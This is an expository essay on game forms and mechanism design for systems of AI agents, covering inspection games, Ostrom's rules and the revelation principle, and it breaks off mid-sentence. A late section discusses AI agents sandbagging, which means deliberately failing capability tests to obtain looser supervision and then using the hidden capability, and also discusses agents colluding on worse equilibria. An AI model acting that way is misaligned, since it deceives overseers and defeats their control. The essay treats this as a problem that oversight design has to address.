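# Searching over game forms: choosing information, move order and authority in interactions with AI agents

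## What is a game form, and how does choosing one differ from choosing a strategy?

A game form is the set of rules of an interaction: who takes part, who moves when, what each party sees, who has the final say, and which outcome follows from their actions. A game consists of a game form plus what the parties want. Most of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other parties' choices, takes the rules as fixed and works out how to play under them. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, instead starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it.

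Both kinds of question come up with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Anyone who sets several agents to work on one job has to decide whether one agent reviews another's output, what the reviewer sees, and whether a person signs off at the end. Those are choices of game form. In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk at a workshop on cooperative AI, the political scientist James Fearon used the term game play for choosing a strategy and game design for choosing a game form. He found it fairly clear how AI could help with game play but less clear how it could help with game design, and asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design".

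### The parts of a game form

The term goes back to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who needed it for a proof. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) he confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting, in which a voter gets a better result by misstating a preference. A claim about every possible set of preferences needs an object that stays put while the preferences vary. Gibbard's object was a game with the utilities taken off the outcomes. The slides by Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, quote his fuller wording: "any scheme which makes an outcome depend on individual actions of some specified sort". In symbols, a game form is

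G = (N, S₁, …, Sₙ, X, g), with g : S₁ × … × Sₙ → X

where N is the set of n players, Sᵢ is the set of strategies open to player i, X is the set of possible outcomes, and the outcome function g turns each combination of strategies into one outcome. Give every player a utility function uᵢ, which puts a number (a payoff) on each outcome, and the pair (G, u) is a game.

In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) uses the American presidential election of 2000 to illustrate the difference between outcomes and payoffs. The outcome was the fact that George W. Bush won, and the payoffs were how each participant felt about it. Hurwicz concludes that legislation can change the game form directly but can affect the payoffs only by changing the form.

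An extensive game form uses a tree to show the move order and information that the compact notation leaves implicit in the strategies. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, build one from seven components: the players, the outcomes, the tree, a division of its decision points among the players, the information sets, the choices at each point, and a function that assigns an outcome to each end point. They add that this is not yet a game because it doesn't include preferences.

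An information set is a group of decision points that the player who must move cannot tell apart. Every point in the group must offer the same choices, since otherwise the player could use the choices to tell the points apart. A strategy is a complete plan that names one choice for each of the player's information sets, so it cannot prescribe different choices at two points in the same set. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves without modeling time. One player moves first in the tree, the other moves without learning what the first one did, and the points where the second player might be form a single information set.

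A game form's rules can also include a random draw. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers game forms that assign a lottery over outcomes to each combination of strategies. Players then compare these lotteries by their average payoffs.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When players can see earlier moves, theorists usually also require each reply to be the player's best one when the time comes to make it, so that no plan rests on a threat the player would not carry out. They call such an equilibrium subgame perfect.

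Authority is the right to make a decision final, and it includes the rights to veto, to delegate and to restrict another's options. A game form represents authority through who decides at each decision point, which choices they have there, and how far the outcome depends on those choices, so authority needs no separate component. The designer chooses the game form and has a goal for its outcomes. A mechanism is a game form chosen so that self-interested play serves the designer's goal, though many economists, including Hurwicz, use "mechanism" and "game form" interchangeably.

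### Solving a form and choosing one

Hurwicz's main contribution was to treat the mechanism as the unknown in the problem. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns the outcome. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) explain that they used the word "design" in the title of *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* because economists had traditionally taken the economic system as given, while the new approach searches for a better one.

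*The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) describes how Hurwicz first separated the environment (preferences, resources, technology) from the mechanism. Earlier theorists had asked what equilibria a particular form has, but Hurwicz then started with the properties that outcomes ought to have and asked whether any form would produce them. Economists use the term "implementation" for finding a form whose equilibria give the outcomes the designer wants.

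Written out, the search has two levels. The inner problem predicts play under one form G. It looks for a set of strategies σ(G) such that

uᵢ(g(σ)) ≥ uᵢ(g(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)) for every player i and every strategy sᵢ in Sᵢ

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. The outer problem compares forms by that predicted play:

choose G in 𝒢 to maximise V(G, σ(G))

Here 𝒢 is the set of forms the designer could set up, and V is the designer's value. Ordinary game-solving covers only the inner problem. The designer has to solve that problem for every candidate form, or find an argument that makes it unnecessary to check most of them. The best-known such argument, the revelation principle, often lets theorists limit the search to direct mechanisms, in which each player only reports its private information and a fixed rule picks the outcome. Automated mechanism design uses an algorithm to do the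 search.

A player comparing strategies holds everyone else's strategy constant, as the inequality shows, but a designer comparing game forms cannot, because a change of rules may lead every player to behave differently. For example, a designer considering whether to let the reviewer see more cannot assume that the agents under review will behave as before.

V takes G as an argument because two forms can share the same equilibrium outcomes and still differ in ways that matter to the people who take part in them. Postlewaite and Schmeidler compare two forms that both reproduce the result of a competitive market. One requires each agent to reveal its full, true preferences, while the other requires it to reveal only the trade it would make at the market price. In the first form, an agent that plays its part correctly may lose everything it owns if others deviate from theirs.

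Three further issues need settling before the formula gives an answer. A form may have several equilibria, and the designer then has to say whether it assumes the best, assumes the worst or has grounds to expect a particular one. The designer may not know the players' preferences, in which case V becomes an average over the possibilities. The prediction of what a form will produce may also be unreliable. Postlewaite and Schmeidler give the example of the drafting of the American constitution, where much of the argument was about which results a given set of rules would produce, rather than which results the delegates preferred. This difficulty is likely to be at least as serious with AI agents whose behaviour nobody can yet derive from first principles.

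### A worker and a checker under five forms

Suppose an AI agent, the worker, does a job either carefully or sloppily. A second agent, the checker, is responsible for the result. The checker can inspect the work or trust it, and can reject or repair the work only if it inspects it. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff first and the checker's second.

| | Inspect | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
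| Sloppy | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

The worker gets 2 for careful work whether or not the checker inspects it, and for sloppy work gets 3 if it passes and 0 if the checker inspects. The checker does better not spending effort on inspecting careful work, but inspecting sloppy work at least salvages something. All five forms have the same actions and payoffs, and differ only in information, move order and authority.

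| Form | Who decides, and who sees what | Equilibrium play | Worker gets | Checker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker decides all | The worker chooses its effort and whether an inspection takes place | Sloppy, trust | 3 | 0 |
| Simultaneous | Each chooses without seeing the other's choice | Careful half the time, inspect a third of the time | 2 | 2 |
| Checker first | The worker sees the checker's choice before it starts | Inspect, careful | 2 | 3 |
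| Public rate | The checker binds itself to an inspection rate; the worker sees the rate but not the draw | Rate of one in three, careful | 2 | 3.67 |
| Worker first | The checker sees the worker's effort before it chooses | Careful, trust | 2 | 4 |

If the worker makes every decision, the interaction is no longer strategic. The worker chooses among four combinations, and sloppy work without inspection gives it the highest payoff. The checker is still nominally part of the arrangement but receives 0.

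In the simultaneous form, no pair of definite choices is stable. The checker prefers to trust a careful worker and inspect a sloppy one, while the worker prefers to be sloppy when trusted and careful when inspected. So both have to randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Let p be the probability of careful work. The checker gets 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from inspecting and 4p from trusting, and these are equal at p = 1/2, where both come to 2. Let q be the probability of inspection. The worker gets 2 from being careful and 3(1 − q) from being sloppy, and these are equal at q = 1/3.

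When the checker moves first and the worker can see its move, the worker is careful if inspected (a payoff of 2 rather than 0) and sloppy if trusted (3 rather than 2). The checker therefore gets 3 from inspecting and 0 from trusting, so it inspects every time. Because the work is always careful, the inspections never find anything, but they still reduce the checker's payoff.

The public rate depends on commitment, a binding choice of later behaviour that the others can observe before they move. The worker knows q and is willing to take care if 2 ≥ 3(1 − q), which means q ≥ 1/3. Below a third, the worker is sloppy and the checker earns only q. Careful work earns the checker 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q, so it wants the lowest rate that keeps the worker careful. At exactly one in three the checker earns 11/3, or about 3.67, assuming that the worker, who is then indifferent, takes care. A slightly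 higher rate makes this assumption unnecessary and lowers the checker's payoff only slightly. Subgame perfection is also needed here. Without it, the worker could threaten to be sloppy at any rate under 90 per cent, and the checker would give in and earn 3.1. This would still count as an equilibrium, although a worker facing a rate of 50 per cent would in fact take care.

The draw must be hidden from the worker. If the worker could see in advance whether its job would be inspected, it would take care only on inspected jobs. The checker would then earn 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.

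When the worker moves first and its effort is visible, the checker trusts careful work (for a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and inspects sloppy work (1 rather than 0). The worker foresees this and takes care, because it gets 2 for careful work and 0 for sloppy work. The checker then gets 4, the largest payoff in the table, without inspecting. It still needs the power to inspect, because if it could see sloppy work but not respond to it, the worker would go back to being sloppy.

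The checker inspects one time in three in both the simultaneous form and the public-rate form, but it earns 2 in the first and 3.67 in the second. In the simultaneous form, the checker must be willing to inspect at the moment of choice, and it is willing only because half the work is sloppy. Committing to a public rate removes that requirement. The checker can't do better by changing only its strategy within the simultaneous form. Against a worker that is careful half the time, inspecting, trusting and any mixture of the two all yield 2, so a more capable checker would gain nothing unless the worker changed too. If the game trees for the simultaneous form and the form where the worker goes first are both drawn with the worker at the top, they differ only in whether the checker's two decision points share an information set. They do in the simultaneous form, so the checker can't tell them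 apart. Being able to do so doubles its payoff.

The available strategies differ from form to form, although the actions do not. The checker has two definite strategies in the simultaneous form. It has four when it sees the worker's effort, because each strategy must then specify a reply to care and a reply to sloppiness. Under a public rate, its strategy is a number between 0 and 1. When the worker decides everything, the checker has no choice to make. A list of good strategies for one form therefore may not make sense in another.

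Whether the worker-first form is best depends on the designer's priorities and on the payoffs. Letting the worker decide everything gives the worker 3 instead of 2 but the checker 0 instead of 4. A designer would therefore choose that form if it cared only about the worker, or if it valued a unit for the worker at more than four times a unit for the checker. As for the payoffs, suppose that repairing sloppy work takes so much effort that the checker gets −1 from inspecting it instead of 1. The checker would then let sloppy work pass even when it saw it, the worker would count on that, and both the worker-first and simultaneous forms would yield the checker 0. The forms in which the checker commits itself beforehand would still yield it 3 and 3.67. Because changing this one payoff turns the best of the five forms into one of the worst, a designer that is unsure about the payoffs has reason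 to prefer the public rate.

### Ostrom's rules as parts of a game form

Five forms are few enough to list by hand, but real arrangements have far more parts that someone could change. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the most useful inventory of these parts while studying how people govern shared fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she breaks any such situation into seven working parts, the same ones a theorist must specify to write down a game. She then names seven types of rule, each acting on one part. The last two columns below translate them into the terms of a game form.

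| Type of rule | What it settles | Part of the game form | With the worker and the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist and how many hold each | Division of decision points among roles | Whether there is a checker at all, or two |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | The set of players | Whether a copy of the worker may serve as checker |
| Choice | Which actions a role has | Choices at each information set | Whether the worker can decide on inspection |
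| Aggregation | How decisions combine into a result | The outcome function | Whether one checker can reject work or two must agree |
| Information | Who may, must or must not tell whom what | Information sets, and any moves that consist of sending a message | Whether effort, or the draw, is visible |
| Payoff | How benefits and costs fall on roles | Rewards and charges written into the outcomes | Whether the worker pays for repairs |
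| Scope | Which outcomes the participants can affect | The set of outcomes | Whether rejection can undo work already in use |

A payoff rule can attach a fine, a fee or a bonus to an outcome. It doesn't change the players' preferences, which are not part of a game form, but those preferences then rank the altered outcomes differently. This is Hurwicz's indirect route. Move order has no row of its own. Ostrom gives "first mover" as an example of a position and speaks of actions at particular points in a decision tree, so order falls under position and choice rules. Authority is split between choice rules, which determine whether a player may act at all, and aggregation rules, which determine how much the act counts in the result.

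The case studies coded by Ostrom's team give an idea of how large 𝒢 can be. They contain 27 different boundary rules and 112 different choice rules, which make 3,024 possible pairs before counting the other five types of rule. Ostrom had hoped to find out statistically which specific rules went with success, but the rules that worked varied so much from site to site that she looked for broader regularities instead, such as clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, and sanctions that start low. This variation fits the example of the worker and the checker, where changing one payoff was enough to reorder the forms.

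She also objected that modellers habitually treat players as trapped in their game until an outside official introduces better rules. No government managed any of the 44 groups of inshore fishers in the material. Eleven had no organisation, and the other 33 had worked out informal rules on who could fish where and how. Players can therefore design the game themselves, at an earlier stage or in another forum. This complicates V, because players who write their own rules may not agree on what the rules are for.

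Computer scientists have since turned the framework into software. *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021) and its later journal version, *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2022), use logic programming and game theory to work out what follows from a given configuration of rules. This is the inner problem, with the rules supplied from outside. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) uses language models and empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates a game's payoffs from simulations and then looks for equilibria. This method suits games whose payoffs can't be written down directly.

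### Institutions as families of game forms

People rarely describe an institution precisely enough to specify a single game tree. As its title indicates, *Institutions as Families of Game Forms* (Hurwicz, 1996) defines an institution more loosely, as a family of game forms. Carmona (2002), in *On the Notion of Social Institutions*, reports that Hurwicz separated the aspects of a game form that people could have designed differently, which carry the essence of the institution, from those they must take as given, such as physical laws, existing resources and the state of technology.

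The rule that someone other than the worker decides on inspection excludes only the form in which the worker decides everything. Across the other four forms, the checker's payoff ranges from 2 to 4. A company that says it has "independent review" has therefore named an institution but left most of the game form unspecified. Which forms belong to 𝒢 also depends on what the designer can change and what is given. For example, whether the checker can see effort may depend on the monitoring tools that exist. If no tool can show effort, the worker-first form is not in 𝒢, despite its payoff of 4.

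Economists disagree about whether institutions are part of a game's rules. Carmona cites Douglass North for the view that they are the rules, and Andrew Schotter for the view that they are conventions that emerge among players as an equilibrium of a game whose rules already exist. Carmona himself proposes treating an institution as a family of strategies. A legal code, for example, is the set of all behaviour in which illegal acts trigger the prescribed punishment. The advantage is that the punishers become players with their own incentives, whereas an outcome function simply delivers the punishment. Hurwicz, who advised on the work, accepted that the approaches did not contradict each other but denied that Carmona's framework could absorb mechanism design. He thought Carmona's framework models institutions that emerge from play, while mechanism design models those that come from outside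 it or from a sequence of games among different groups.

The definition by game forms is more useful to a designer, because a designer can set the game form. It also separates governance structures from behavioural constitutions, which people who build systems of AI agents easily confuse. A governance structure is the part of a game form that determines who proposes, reviews and decides, and what each of them sees. A behavioural constitution is a written list of rules for AI agents to follow inside a fixed environment. It resembles Carmona's families of strategies, because it prescribes behaviour without changing the game tree. Telling the worker to be careful may well change what it does, but the sloppy branch remains open and still gives a payoff of 3 whenever nobody inspects.

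## Does theory already say which game form is best?

Theory narrows the choice considerably for one large class of problems. Under the revelation principle, if a designer can make binding promises and the agents can work out and report everything relevant, no game form does better than the best direct mechanism. The designer then needs to search only over rules that turn reports into outcomes. But the principle rests on several assumptions, and if one fails, the structure of the game form can matter again.

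### The revelation principle

Economists call an agent's private information its type, written tᵢ. It includes whatever the agent knows and the designer doesn't, such as the agent's own preferences. Take any game form with outcome function g, and an equilibrium in which an agent of type tᵢ plays the strategy sᵢ(tᵢ). From these, build a direct mechanism with the rule

h(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ))

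The designer asks each agent to report its type, then plays for it the strategy that the reported type would have played in the original form. If everyone reports honestly, the outcome does not change. Suppose an agent of type tᵢ could gain by reporting t′ᵢ. Then it could have made the same gain in the original form by playing sᵢ(t′ᵢ) instead of sᵢ(tᵢ), which contradicts the assumption that the original strategies were an equilibrium. So honest reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism. This holds even if the original form had many rounds, because a strategy is a complete plan for all of them.

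An auction illustrates the construction. Two bidders each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own value. The higher sealed bid wins, and the winner pays its bid. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. In the direct version, the bidders report their values, and the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. If the other bidder reports truthfully, a bidder with value v that reports r wins with probability r and earns v − r/2 when it wins. Its expected gain, r(v − r/2), is highest at r = v, so it does best to report its true value.

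The designer then only has to choose h so that no type gains by posing as another. Rounds of bargaining, committees and appeals add nothing, since each has a direct counterpart with the same outcome. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, point out that this reduction also makes some design problems solvable in polynomial time, where the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

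A smaller search may still contain no good rule. The best-known limit is Gibbard's theorem on voting, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. It applies to rules that leave nothing to chance, when there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, honesty is always every agent's best choice only if one agent dictates the result.

According to *A Revelation Principle* (1993), several economists found the revelation principle more or less independently in the 1970s. The paper adds that readers often treat its condition, that honesty be an equilibrium, as sufficient when it is only necessary. If honesty can't be an equilibrium under a rule, no game form can produce that rule's outcomes. But even if honesty is an equilibrium, there may be other equilibria, and the agents may play one of those.

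### Solomon's dilemma and the unwanted equilibrium

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, show how serious this gap is when the agents all know the state (the facts that ought to determine the outcome) and the designer doesn't. Suppose every agent announces the state. If they agree, the designer carries out the outcome meant for that state, and if they disagree, everyone gets something bad. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is every agent telling the same lie. The designer can't count on agents to settle on the truth just because it is the obvious choice. In Moore and Repullo's example, a manager wants a team to work hard. If one of the dishonest equilibria lets the team shirk, the manager should expect the team to choose it.

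A designer worried about this needs full implementation, which means that every equilibrium in every state must lead to the right outcome. Partial implementation requires only that one equilibrium does. In 1977 the economist Eric Maskin found a condition that any rule must satisfy for full implementation in Nash equilibrium, the basic notion of equilibrium, which doesn't require threats to be credible. Under this condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, an outcome that the rule selects in one state must also be selected in a second state if no agent ranks it lower against any alternative there than they did in the first.

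The biblical story of King Solomon is a good test case. In Open Forum's *The economic wisdom of King Solomon*, Richard Holden describes it as the first reported case of implementation theory. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon orders it cut in two. One woman begs him to give it to the other, who prefers the cut, so he awards the baby to the woman who begged. The order worked because the impostor didn't understand its purpose, and if she had, she would have begged too.

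Could Solomon have written rules that work even when both women understand them? The women, Anna and Beth, both know which of them is the mother. The mother would rather her child go to the other woman than die, while the impostor would rather it die than go to the mother.

| | If Anna is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ranking, best first | Anna gets the child; Beth gets it; cut | Anna gets the child; cut; Beth gets it |
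| Beth's ranking, best first | Beth gets the child; cut; Anna gets it | Beth gets the child; Anna gets it; cut |

Solomon wants Anna to get the child when she is the mother. When Beth is the mother, Anna still ranks that outcome first, and Beth ranks it second instead of last. Since neither woman ranks it lower in the second case, monotonicity requires that Anna get the child then too, but Solomon wants Beth to get it.

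No form can avoid this problem. Suppose that some form gives Anna the child in equilibrium when she is the mother. Beth, the impostor, ranks this outcome last, so she would change her strategy if that led to any other outcome. The form must therefore leave her no way to change the outcome. Now suppose that Beth is the mother and both women play as before. Beth still cannot change the outcome, and Anna does not want to. Their strategies are therefore still an equilibrium, and Anna, now the impostor, gets the child.

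If a mother would pay more for the child than an impostor would, Solomon could add the outcome "Beth gets the child and pays a price between the two amounts". Beth would rank this below "Anna gets the child" if she were an impostor, but above it if she were the mother. Because "Anna gets the child" now falls in her ranking when she is the mother, monotonicity no longer rules out a solution. A designer who is stuck may therefore need to add outcomes rather than rearrange the moves.

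Money does not always help, though, because the payments are often what the designer wants to get right. Moore and Repullo imagine a bridge that costs less than the households are jointly willing to pay. Initially every household would pay up to 1, but then one household becomes willing to pay up to 100. The bridge is now more attractive to that household and no less attractive to the others, so a monotonic rule cannot charge that household more than before. Any rule that links contributions to willingness to pay therefore violates monotonicity.

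Maskin also showed that with three or more agents, monotonicity is sufficient as long as no single agent can veto an outcome that everyone else ranks first. But the general proofs have drawn criticism because, as Holden, Kartik and Tercieux note, they rely on devices such as "integer games", in which agents who disagree compete by naming numbers. These games eliminate unwanted equilibria in theory, but few theorists expect anyone to use one.

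### What extra stages add, and how little doubt it takes to undo them

Moore and Repullo's answer was to let agents move in sequence and count only equilibria in which threats are credible. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with a buyer and a seller. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and costs nothing to produce. Both parties can see the quality but a court can't, so they can't simply write a contract that ties the price to quality. They want the good always to be sold, at a price equal to its value to the buyer.

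This target is not monotonic, even with money. A sale at 10 is right for low quality, and higher quality only makes it more attractive to the buyer, while the seller's preferences don't change. So no form can achieve the target as its only Nash equilibrium outcome. The sequential form works as follows:

1. The buyer announces the quality. If the announcement is "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
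2. If the announcement is "low", the seller can accept it, in which case the buyer pays 10 and the game ends, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and gets an offer to buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who keeps the good.

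The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

| Course of play | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts the offer | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses the offer | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

We can solve this by starting from the last stage. When quality is high, a challenged buyer accepts, because −1 is better than −2. The seller therefore gains by challenging (15 instead of 10), and the buyer, who foresees this, tells the truth and gets 0. When quality is low, a challenged buyer refuses, because −4 is better than −5. A challenge would cost the seller 14, so the seller doesn't challenge, and the buyer can safely announce "low".

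The stages matter because, when quality is high, the buyer could announce "low" and threaten to refuse the offer if challenged. A seller who believed this threat would not challenge, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer gains 4. Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium because a buyer who faced the offer would accept it.

The method applies widely. Moore and Repullo prove that with three or more agents, and at least one divisible good such as money that everyone wants, a designer can fully implement any rule that gives one outcome for each state, and three stages are enough. The result can also hold for two agents if the form allows enough of the good to be thrown away as a punishment. They acknowledge that in these all-purpose forms, agents move simultaneously at each stage and have "unconvincingly rich" sets of strategies. They find much simpler forms for some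 specific problems. For example, when households decide on a public good and can compensate one another in money, agents can take turns, and each agent's preferences need to be known by only one other agent.

Everything so far assumes that quality is common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues replace this with signals that are almost always right. In one version, the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's. Suppose the seller expects buyers to be honest, and a buyer who has seen a high signal announces "low". The seller has probably seen a high signal too, but she concludes that the buyer saw a low one and trusts the buyer's signal over her own. She doesn't challenge, and the buyer saves 4. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, however rare the errors are. Even if the parties can randomise, no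 sequence of equilibria approaches honest play as the errors vanish.

With a different pattern of errors, the game form also gains a bad equilibrium, in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. The buyer would take a surprise challenge as a sign that quality is low and refuse the offer. The seller would therefore expect about −2 or −4 from challenging, compared with 10 from keeping quiet. Subgame perfection had excluded the buyer's threat to refuse, but the threat is credible again because the buyer would now believe that quality is low.

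Aghion and colleagues prove that this problem affects every sequential form with finitely many strategies that fully implements a non-monotonic rule under common knowledge. For each such form, some arbitrarily small doubts create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. A designer who wants protection against all such doubts can therefore implement only rules that satisfy Maskin's condition, and loses the extra rules that sequential moves had made possible.

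How much this matters depends on which doubts are realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, points out that monotonicity would exclude ordinary practices such as paying more to workers with better outside offers. It considers only doubts under which each player knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. That restriction seems to fit many settings, but it wouldn't help the form above, where honesty broke down because the buyer was better informed. Holden, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, reports that he and others have since proposed mechanisms that withstand incomplete information and some departures from rationality. He still concludes that robust policies need to be simple.

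### A designer who cannot commit

In the proof of the revelation principle, the designer applies the rule h after hearing the reports. A designer who isn't bound to h may be tempted to depart from it. Suppose a seller promises a price of 12 to any buyer who admits to valuing a good at 14. Once the buyer has admitted it, the seller would rather charge 14. A buyer who expects this won't admit it, so honest reporting breaks down even though everyone understands the rules.

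A designer that can't commit to how it will use agents' reports can benefit from knowing less. If an intermediary passes on only part of what an agent reports, the agent may be more honest than in a direct mechanism, because the designer can't exploit information it doesn't receive. In a list of criticisms of the revelation principle, Wu credits Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz with pointing out that it may fail under imperfect commitment, and Larry Epstein and Michael Peters with a similar point about several designers who compete for the same agents. Each competing designer can commit to its own mechanism but can't control its rivals', and agents may have information about the rivals' mechanisms as well as about themselves. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies designers that tell different agents different things about how their mechanisms work,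 which is of no use to a single designer with no private information of its own.

Sometimes the designer loses nothing by being unable to commit to a reward rule. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) looks for conditions under which agents who choose what evidence to disclose produce the same outcome whether or not the rule is binding.

### Agents with limits

A direct mechanism can require far more communication than the form it replaces. If 20 items are for sale and the value of each depends on which others a bidder gets, a bidder's complete report lists a value for each of 1,048,575 possible bundles. An auctioneer who asks questions in steps can skip the bundles that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

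*Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) examines two restrictions that are harmless according to the principle. The first is that agents report their whole type in a single step. Using several steps can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear, which can make large problems feasible. The second is that agents report honestly. The best honest mechanism sometimes requires the designer to solve an NP-complete problem, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A form that doesn't rely on honest reports can shift that computation from the designer to the agents.

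Agents may not know their own type at the start either. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm consider agents who have to compute or gather information to work out their preferences, and who choose strategically how to do so. These agents must decide what is worth finding out, which a one-step report leaves out. Larson and Sandholm reach an impossibility result for honest revelation in this setting. AI agents that use up resources with every step of computation are in a similar position, so it could well be worth ordering questions to save them pointless work.

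The remaining assumption is that agents recognise their best strategy in the direct mechanism as readily as in the form it replaced. In the auction described earlier, the direct version already halves each report, but a bidder who doesn't understand or believe this may go on halving its value. If both bidders do so, the winner pays a quarter of its value instead of half, and the seller's average revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/6, even though the two auctions are equivalent in theory. Some forms make the best strategy easier to see than others do, and obvious strategy-proofness is a strict standard for this. A designer who doubts that the agents will find their best strategy therefore has reason to choose among forms that are equivalent under the revelation principle.

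### A revelation principle for AI agents

The designer of a system of AI agents doesn't know what the agents can do, and the agents also act after supplying information. The basic principle leaves out both complications. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, preliminary draft, September 2026) proves a version of the principle that covers them.

In this model, an agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how informative its private signal will be. The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then recommends a plan, which names an action for each signal the agent might receive. The agent receives its signal and acts, and its reward can depend on the report, the action and the state. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the same notation covers rewards during training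 and permissions during deployment.

The theorem concerns all mechanisms with one round of messages before the agent acts. A direct mechanism can produce any behaviour that such a mechanism can produce in equilibrium, with the agent reporting its type honestly and following a recommendation that it is able to carry out. The proof is the familiar one, except that the designer turns the agent's original strategy into a recommended plan instead of executing it. A second version covers several agents, whose types also include their beliefs about one another.

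"Report" here includes scores on pre-release tests, answers in an interview, a track record from a trial period, and an action that an agent submits for approval. An agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't fake a capability by passing a test that is beyond it.

This one-sidedness could have invalidated the theorem. Kephart and Conitzer note that the revelation principle can fail when some types can't imitate others. Suppose that type A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, but A can't pass for C. All three want access to a tool, but the designer wants to grant it only to B and C. Granting access to anyone who claims to be C works, because C tells the truth, B lies, and A can't make the claim. No honest mechanism can achieve this, because it would have to grant access to anyone who claims to be B, and A can make that claim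 too.

Bergemann and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if A can pass for B, and B for C, then A can pass for C. They also assume that an agent able to imitate another can send every message the other could. These assumptions are plausible for capabilities, since an agent that can pass all of B's tests can pass all the tests that B can pass, including C's. They are less obviously true of evidence about what an agent wants.

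Because the agent acts after reporting, the mechanism has to give it reasons both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation. These incentives have to be checked together, because an agent that would lose by understating its capability or by disobeying, if it did either one alone, might gain by doing both. For example, it could hide a capability, get the looser supervision meant for a weaker agent, and then use what it hid. The rewards have to make every such combination unprofitable.

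The theorem lets a designer ignore the format of the exchange before the action. Whether the agent negotiates, answers a questionnaire or picks from a menu of permission levels, some scheme of honest reports and recommendations does equally well. The designer must still choose the plans and the rewards, which can be hard. When the possibilities are finite and rewards don't depend on the state, a linear program can quickly check whether any rewards support a given policy, but there is no comparably fast general method for finding the best policy.

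Two of the theorem's assumptions also caused trouble earlier. The first is that the designer can commit. The theorem does not cover a developer who promises to treat an agent well for revealing a capability and later uses the revelation to restrict it. The second is partial implementation, which means that honest and obedient play must be an equilibrium but need not be the only one. With several agents, this leaves room for collusion, which Bergemann and colleagues expect future work on full implementation to address. Until then, a designer who relies on the theorem needs another reason to think the agents will not coordinate on a worse equilibrium.

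The model also requires agents whose behaviour fits stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues accept "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour, but acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, the text given to an AI model. The designer also needs probabilities for the possible types, and these may be wrong.

The theory covers time only in a limited way. A long series of steps can count as one large action, but a designer who revises the rules along the way needs a different theory. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that a general form of the principle can fail when play and communication continue over several stages.

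Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem compares only mechanisms that share the same physical arrangement. It takes as given what signals the agents will receive before they act, and in the version with several agents they all act at once. If a worker and a checker choose without seeing each other's choice, the theorem implies that the designer needn't look for a cleverer form of communication beforehand than honest reports and recommendations. It doesn't compare that arrangement with one in which the checker sees the worker's effort before choosing, and that change alone raised the checker's payoff from 2 to 4.

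## What changes when the designer decides who knows what?

In a review of research on persuasion, Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence behaviour: change the incentives, make an action easier, or provide information. A designer splits a player's information sets by providing information and merges them by withholding it. Either change can help or hurt that player, because the other players respond to it.

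### Why a player can lose by knowing more

A player whose information set splits keeps every old strategy, since it can still make the same choice at both points, and gains new ones. Someone who decides alone therefore can't lose. Let ω be the unknown state of the world, s a signal about it, and u(a, ω) the payoff from action a. Then

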